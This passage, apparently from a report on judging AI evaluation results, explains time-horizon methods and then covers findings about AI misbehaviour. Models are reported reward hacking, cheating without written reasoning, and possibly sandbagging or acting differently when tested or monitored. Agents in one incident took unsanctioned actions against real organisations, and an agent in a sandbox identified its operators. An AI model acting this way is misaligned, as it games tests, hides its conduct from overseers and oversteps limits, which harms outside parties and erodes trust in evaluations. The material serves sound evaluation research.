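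A reader who needs a single number can choose the part of the curve that fits the question. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while small ones show what people with less money could. Irregular has proposed looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise as the extra tokens go to runs that were never going to succeed. An evaluator can set the budget at the lowest point to avoid overspending. But that budget may differ between models, so in a comparison, choosing one to suit the first model could put the second at a disadvantage.

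Evaluators may eventually estimate parts of the curve with far fewer tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and 50 million tokens per run. A statistical model fitted to just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could already distinguish successive generations of models. But new models also solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and the short runs can't reliably predict which tasks those will be, so the method is more useful for detecting that a model is better than for finding the limit of its capabilities.

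### What shared tools leave unequal

Evaluators can remove some accidental differences by using the same software. AISI developed Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations, and many other organisations use it. An evaluator can write a task once in Inspect and run different developers' models on it with the same tools, limits and scoring. If the evaluator publishes the code, others can check what it did or repeat the test. METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023, but announced in January 2026 that it was moving to Inspect.

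The move tested how much the infrastructure matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compared five models on the same tasks in both systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the three Anthropic models showed no significant difference. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold somehow got slightly better performance from the two OpenAI models. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria, 1.7 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 78 minutes in Inspect, 1.3 times Claude's. Neither system was designed to favour a developer, but the choice of system noticeably changed the comparison between the two companies.

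The effect did not hold when METR repeated the comparison with its newer set of tasks. On those tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. All of these estimates have wide margins of error. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the changes in its published figures, and that the new infrastructure caused a relatively small share.

Evaluators who all use Inspect may still test models with different scaffolds, because Inspect can run many of them. Even with the same scaffold, the developers' own settings may not be equivalent. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect with one scaffold for all six models in their main experiment, but still had to choose how much reasoning each model should do before acting. They chose "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. Each company defines its own levels, so nobody can tell from the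 names whether the two settings are equal.

They also had Inspect summarise the earlier part of a run once it reached 130,000 tokens, a limit based on the model with the smallest context window. Models with larger context windows therefore got no benefit from the extra room. This is a reasonable way to treat the models identically, but a customer wouldn't normally restrict a better model like this.

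Developers divide text into tokens in different ways and charge different prices for them, so two models with the same token budget may receive different amounts of text and cost different amounts to run. An evaluator could instead set equal budgets in dollars or hours, but then a price cut or a faster server could change the ranking without any change to the models.

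## Turning task results into a time horizon

When the runs are finished, the evaluator knows how often each model passed each task. Averaging these pass rates gives a number that depends on how many easy tasks the suite contains. METR's time horizon instead expresses the results as a length of human working time.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR hires people to do its tasks and times how long they take. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

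METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For three attempts, it multiplies the times together and takes the cube root. If two people finish a task in 1 hour and a third takes 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 3 hours 20 minutes, because one slow time raises it much more. A fourth person who gave up wouldn't count. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a METR researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

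Each agent attempts every task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds of success = (h/t)^k

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. For each model, METR chooses the values of h and k that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

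For a model with h = 4 hours and k = 1, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

So this model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

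To get a confidence interval, METR resamples its data. It draws task families at random, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts because repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the fitted curves would predict if attempts were independent. Running every task twenty times would therefore narrow the interval much less than it would if attempts were independent.

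METR resamples separately for each model, so its published intervals are poorly suited to comparing models from different developers. When two models take the same test, chance in which tasks METR chose affects both scores in much the same way. If the suite has too few hard eight-hour tasks, both horizons may come out too long while the ratio between them barely changes. Overlapping intervals therefore don't by themselves show that two models are tied. To compare two models, an evaluator should draw one sample of tasks, refit both curves to it, record the ratio and repeat.

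### The gap between 50% and 80%

At 80% success the odds are 4. Setting (h/t)^k equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/k).

The slope alone therefore determines how far apart the two horizons are. With h fixed at 4 hours:

| k | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 41% | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 94% | 20% | 2 hours |

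The ranking of two models can depend on whether a developer quotes the 50% or the 80% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes, so it leads the 4-hour model with a slope of 2 on the 50% horizon but is far behind it on the 80% horizon.

Real slopes can be shallow. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a k of about 0.6.

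A model's estimated time horizon can also fall when its results improve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The real model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks and therefore the 50% horizon.

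In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that a model that improves on tasks it rarely passes can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, says METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

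Buyers might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to using the same success rate at every task length, arguing that this probably understates how fast AI is approaching human performance. It prefers to measure agents relative to people, but concedes that the resulting horizons, including the 444 billion minutes (about 845,000 years) in its title, are quite sensitive to the human baselines.

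### METR's task suites

METR's first time-horizon suite, in 2025, had 170 tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Many of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. The new suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research tasks from another called RE-Bench.

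The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the original 14, but on only five of the 31, and the rest have estimated times. METR accepted weaker evidence about how long these tasks take in return for having more of them, and the extra tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times.

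The change of suite moved the horizons of models that had not changed at all. These are METR's estimates at the January release, in minutes, with 95% intervals for the new suite:

| Model | Developer | 2025 estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | OpenAI | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
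| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's in 2025 and 1.5 times in January. METR updated its software at the same time, but attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance. The size of Anthropic's apparent lead therefore depended on which tasks METR included, even though METR gave both models the same ones.

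The update also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131, because estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, and says the update showed how important it is to define what kinds of tasks a suite should represent.

### Running out of hard tasks

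The original suite was built for weaker models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the first time horizons took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6, released that month, was too strong for even the enlarged suite to measure well.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is lopsided because its upper end depends on the tasks the model failed, and there were few of them. METR's suite includes 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. Those successes make a very short horizon implausible, but if a resample omits some of the few failures, little stops the fitted curve from extending far to the right. The upper bound of 66 hours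 is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. When METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, three of which Opus 4.6 had passed on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at this kind of optimisation work.

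METR warned in May 2026 about measurements above 16 hours, so if one model had a published figure of 20 hours and another had 30, the difference would not have justified ranking the second model higher.

The difficulty remained in November, when METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

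Longer tasks would make strong models easier to measure, but timing people on them is expensive because one attempt at a 24-hour task takes a person three working days. New tasks can also change a model's horizon even when the model stays the same. The January update changed GPT-5's by 55%, so a rise that coincides with a change of suite may not all be progress.

The horizon is also harder to interpret for longer tasks. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that few very long tasks meet this condition. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, for example, in a way it can't divide the debugging of a single failing test. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage to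 work on projects of almost any size, provided other agents can divide up the work and keep good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A METR colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would distinguish projects that are merely big from those that have to be done step by step.

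### The March correction and other curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly penalised steep slopes. This technique, called regularisation, can stop a curve from following noise too closely, but here it made every curve shallower than the data warranted. According to METR, this generally made the 50% horizon too long for strong models and too short for weak ones, and made the 80% horizon too short for both. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

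This kind of error exaggerates a strong model's lead over a weak one, and therefore progress over time. It distorts comparisons between equally strong models less, because it affects both about equally.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, some gave all models the same slope, and others assumed no particular shape. Across these fits, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, in some cases doubling them. So METR's usual curve probably overestimates the newest models' 50% horizons and underestimates their 80% horizons, though the alternative estimates generally stayed inside the published intervals.

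The version with a common slope best predicted results on tasks that METR had held back. Estimating a separate slope for every model seems to add more noise than information. A common slope would also simplify comparisons between developers, because the 50% and 80% horizons would always rank models in the same order.

Even a larger change to the curve can leave model rankings largely the same. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, then compared it with exponential decay, in which each extra hour of task length reduces the chance of success by the same fraction. Under exponential decay, a model with a 4-hour horizon would pass 84% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 80% and 33% in the logistic example above. The two methods ranked the models very similarly and gave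 horizons of the same order of magnitude. But neither curve explains how a model solves a problem, and the horizons apply only to that set of problems and the human times chosen for it.

### AISI's cyber horizon

AISI uses the same approach for its narrow cyber suite but focuses on the 80% horizon. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes of an expert's time. AISI specifies that this figure applies only under the token cap and only to tasks that resemble those in the suite.

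By May 2026, AISI had timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human baselines for the six tasks of eight hours or more. It resamples the tasks and the runs 1,000 times to calculate uncertainty intervals.

A suite stays useful for longer with an 80% threshold than with a 50% one, because a model's success rate drops below 80% on shorter tasks. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the token cap, and GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. The suite lacked longer tasks that either model might have failed, so the upper ends of both models' intervals were very high. AISI's two cyber ranges are harder, but two tasks aren't enough to fit a curve.

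The levels aren't comparable with METR's. A 50% horizon for software work is weak evidence about an 80% horizon for hacking under a tight token cap. Trends are easier to compare, and AISI calculated one from METR's data at the same 80% threshold. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months it had estimated for cyber tasks in February. The agreement is some evidence that neither trend is an artifact of its task suite, although METR's suite also includes some cyber tasks and both evaluators tested many of the same models.

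### How wrong the human times could be

METR's calculation treats each human completion time as exact, but the times are imprecise. From tasks that several people had completed, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For estimated times, 80% fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the 228-task suite rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timing.

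These errors probably make the longest recorded times too long on the whole, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Suppose METR records one task at 20 hours. Few tasks in the suite are really that long, so this one is more likely to be a 12-hour task that METR overestimated than a 30-hour task that it underestimated.

METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This suggested that correcting the human times would lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated times can't account for the long horizons.

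Ignoring failed human attempts creates an error in the other direction. If one expert finishes a task in 3 hours and three others give up, METR records 3 hours, although most experts would evidently need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous blogger, also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published figure of 12 hours could become about 5 or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

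The doubling time is stable because an error that scales every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio between any two horizons. For the same reason, such an error doesn't affect comparisons between developers.

An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. That would make the strongest models' horizons too short and the published trend slower than the true one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. METR says the people who attempt its software tasks have more experience than those who attempt its machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, so this kind of mismatch is possible.

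Another reason METR thinks its recorded times are probably too long is that its contractors start each task without background knowledge, while a professional doing similar work already knows the code, the tools and the colleagues to ask. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. This makes the baseline clearer, but it also means a company can't equate a model's two-hour horizon with two hours of its own senior engineer's time.

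### Whether longer tasks are harder

The method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. Here the models are the students, and a task is difficult if even strong models tend to fail it. They then fitted a flexible curve to see how this difficulty varied with human time.

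Difficulty rose with task length roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, and it moved some horizon estimates outside METR's published intervals. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are older models, so the finding affects estimates of past AI progress more than comparisons of the current leading models. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

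Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's own revised horizons did. This partly vindicates METR's chart, whose numbers may be a good measure of a model's general ability on these tasks even where the label in minutes or hours is misleading. The ability score is what matters to someone who only wants to know which developer's model is better.

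Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate as tasks get longer. If 30-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 10-hour ones, a small improvement could triple a model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend rechecking how difficulty relates to the time humans need whenever an evaluator adds longer tasks or moves to another field. In some fields, the relationship is weak. METR found that human time poorly predicted AI success in understanding video, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

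### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Critics also dispute how relevant the tasks are to ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart for often implying that AI will soon replace much of the world's knowledge workforce, when it measures success on a particular set of software tasks.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so that the test is fair to both people and agents. Most jobs, however, involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR says an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across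 all economically valuable tasks.

METR defends the trend mainly by pointing to similar exponential growth that it found in other fields, though at different levels. In a follow-up published by Transformer, the critic replied that many of those results rely on annotators' guesses of how long tasks take humans, that the tasks have similar problems with realism, and that developers train their models aggressively for the same benchmarks. If so, the results share some errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

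Training for benchmarks is a bigger problem for comparisons between developers than unrealistic tasks are. Every model faces the same unrealistic tasks, but one developer may have trained its model more than its rivals did on similar ones. That model could then have a longer time horizon without being any more useful to customers. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which prevents developers from training on those exact tasks but not on similar ones.

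## Finding cheating, hidden ability and broken tasks

A score can mislead for reasons other than training on similar tasks. Reward hacking or having seen the answers before raises a model's score, sandbagging or refusing lowers it, and a faulty task can raise or lower it. Evaluators can rarely tell from the score alone which of these has happened, so they read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did in each run.

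### Answers the model has already seen

A model trained on a test's answers can repeat them without having the skill the test measures, a problem called contamination. Evaluators guard against it by keeping tasks private, and look for it by comparing scores on public and private tasks.

Suppose Model A passes 70% of the public tasks and 50% of the private ones, while its rivals pass 60% and 50%. The public tasks are probably easier, since every model does better on them, but this explains only 10 of the 20 points between Model A's two scores. The rest could come from contamination or from a real strength in the kind of work the public tasks involve. METR interpreted Claude Opus 4.6's strong results on some of its public tasks as that kind of strength.

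This comparison can't detect training that helps equally with public and private tasks. The pseudonymous blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR publishes the topic of every task, so a developer could train on similar ones, perhaps inadvertently. In METR's data at the time, only 14 tasks took people one to four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025. Learning to do one more of them would raise a model's pass rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

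An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. Evaluators treat this as cheating and can find it in the transcript.

### Broken tasks

A task may be impossible because the evaluator left out a file, or too easy because the scoring program accepts wrong answers. If a random 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, two models that should have passed 80 and 60 will pass about 72 and 54. Their order stays the same if neither cheats. But a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so such tasks favour whichever model cheats more successfully.

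Before using a task, evaluators try it out on people and AI agents. METR did this and still had to revise or remove dozens of tasks in January 2026. A task that every strong model fails is worth inspecting, although it may just be hard. Evaluators are less likely to notice a task that is too easy, because nobody is surprised when a strong model passes.

Sometimes the evaluator can't tell whether a model broke the rules on purpose. One METR task forbade most functions of a software library, but the scoring program didn't catch every violation. Models often used the forbidden functions and scored very well. METR didn't know whether they were exploiting the scoring flaw or had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its count of reward hacking.

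### Searching for cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early search for cheating. RE-Bench scores are open-ended, so METR inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so no score stands out, and METR instead had another AI model read the transcripts. Both methods flagged many runs in which the model had not cheated, so people had to check the results.

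METR also tried both methods on the same set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the methods found five real cases. Both caught two of them, only the AI monitor caught another two, and only the check for high scores caught the fifth.

The score check found 3 cases of cheating and the monitor found 4, with 2 in common, for a total of 5 distinct cases. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed, using a calculation ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so they would have missed about one case. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true total could be higher because both methods may miss subtle cheating.

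The amount of cheating also depends on the task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs, but METR found cheating more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. METR knew of only one similar case among the people who had done its tasks, although they earned more for better scores.

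### AISI's analysis of cyber tests

AISI searched its own cyber tests for cheating and published the results in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The paper defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Calling an action cheating doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive. The tasks all require hacking, but only within their scope. For example, a model may attack the target but not the machine that runs the test.

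AISI used an AI monitor to read the full record of every run and label both the run and individual actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for the five models, each over 475 runs:

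| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between any two of these rates is about 2 points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so the true standard errors are probably larger.

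AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a lot. The choice of test also matters. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its simple ReAct scaffold, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

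The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. Opus 4.7, which decides as it goes how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

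AISI staff also review the transcripts behind all its published capability results. AISI knows of no cheating that got past this review, but it would not know about cheating that nobody noticed.

### How unequal cheating distorts a ranking

AISI's rates cover cheating attempts, many of which may have failed, so readers can't simply subtract them from the models' scores. In the worst case, if every attempt had earned a pass that the model would otherwise have missed and nobody had checked, GPT-5.4 would have gained about 6 points relative to Mythos Preview.

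Reviewing runs for cheating can bias comparisons between models if cheating is easier to catch in some than in others. Suppose two models each cheat their way to 10 passes in 100 runs. Reviewers catch nine of the ten from the model that explains what it is doing, but only five from the model that writes nothing. Once those passes are counted as failures, the first model's score is still one point too high and the second's is five points too high. This could affect comparisons between developers, because evaluators don't always get the same access to every model's reasoning. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed more of their cheating.

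### Scoring the rejected runs

METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the final scores. METR normally counts cheating as failure.

This work matters most on long tasks, where a few successes can greatly affect a model's time horizon. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that some apparent successes on long tasks were cheating.

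Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs, and reviewers reject 10 of the passes. The evaluator can then calculate the score in three ways:

| Treatment of the 10 rejected runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60/100 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 50/100 | 50% |
| Drop them | 50/90 | 56% |

A model that passes 53 of 100 runs without cheating would rank above this one if the evaluator counted the rejected runs as failures, but below it if the evaluator excluded them.

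Counting the ten cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them if it hadn't cheated, while dropping them assumes that it would have passed 56% of them, the same as its other runs. If models cheat more on tasks they can't do honestly, the model would probably have passed some of the ten, but fewer than 56%.

Dropping runs can also raise a model's score. Suppose the model also tried to cheat in 10 of its 40 failed runs. An evaluator that drops every run in which it tried to cheat would get 50/80, or 62.5%, which is higher than the score before anyone checked for cheating.

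And if the rejected runs come mostly from the hardest tasks, dropping them makes the test easier. This was a problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where dropping the cheating runs left no data at all for several informative long tasks. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
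| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is the safest rule for a published ranking, because a developer then can't gain from cheating that the evaluator catches. But the rule may understate what the model can do, so an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities should also publish the number of rejected runs and the score with those runs excluded. Better still, the evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the task, but it then has to rerun the rival models too.

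### Sandbagging and test awareness

Refusals are fairly easy to find because they are usually explicit in the model's output. The evaluator can then test a version of the model with the safeguards off. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate mistake can look just like an unintentional one.

Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks while passing similar harder ones, or improving sharply when the instructions change. They can also search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, as METR did with GPT-5. In December 2025, AISI published a test of ten detection methods in an "auditing game", in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

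A model is more likely to get away with sandbagging if it can tell when it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that AI systems typically can tell, and that they behave better when they notice. METR is concerned that capable models may also adjust their performance on tests of ability.

Evaluators could try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, but METR doesn't know whether this is feasible. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

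METR is also exploring the use of probes to look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Probes could reveal awareness that the model doesn't write down, but an outside evaluator can't run them through an ordinary public interface. Even a reliable probe would show only that the model recognised the test, not that it failed on purpose.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

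AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

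One of these properties is the need to write down reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

This makes sandbagging harder to detect, because reading a model's reasoning works best when the model can't do difficult tasks without writing its reasoning down. In May, METR had concluded that monitoring reasoning was likely to work, partly because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Deliberately failing a question probably takes less thought than solving a 40-minute competition problem. If so, a clean transcript from GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence of honest effort than one from an earlier model.

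Newer models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how common it is in ordinary use. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

Developers who penalise models for detected cheating may only teach them to hide it. METR therefore found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less. A lower rate of detected cheating also doesn't by itself show that one developer's model is more honest than another's.

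### The July 2026 incident at AISI

Agents can also cause trouble outside the test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs involving seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

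Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 in which AISI tested it, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, out of 35. These numbers are a poor basis for comparing the two developers because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agents to treat the task as impossible within its rules. The misconfiguration only partly explains their behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

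AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider their design, with extra checks that each task could be solved as intended. It had made these changes by 1 October, when it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity, though some security work remained.

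The new controls may also affect scores. An agent with restricted internet access can't fetch every tool that an earlier agent could. If a new model does worse than one tested on the same cyber range before the pause, the restrictions could be part of the reason.

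## Testing a developer's claim against independent results

Once an evaluator has dealt with cheating and broken tasks, readers can compare its results with the developer's claim. The two often concern slightly different things, and most of the work in checking a claim is finding these differences. The developer may have tested a different version of the model, or claimed a broader ability than anyone measured.

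### A procedure

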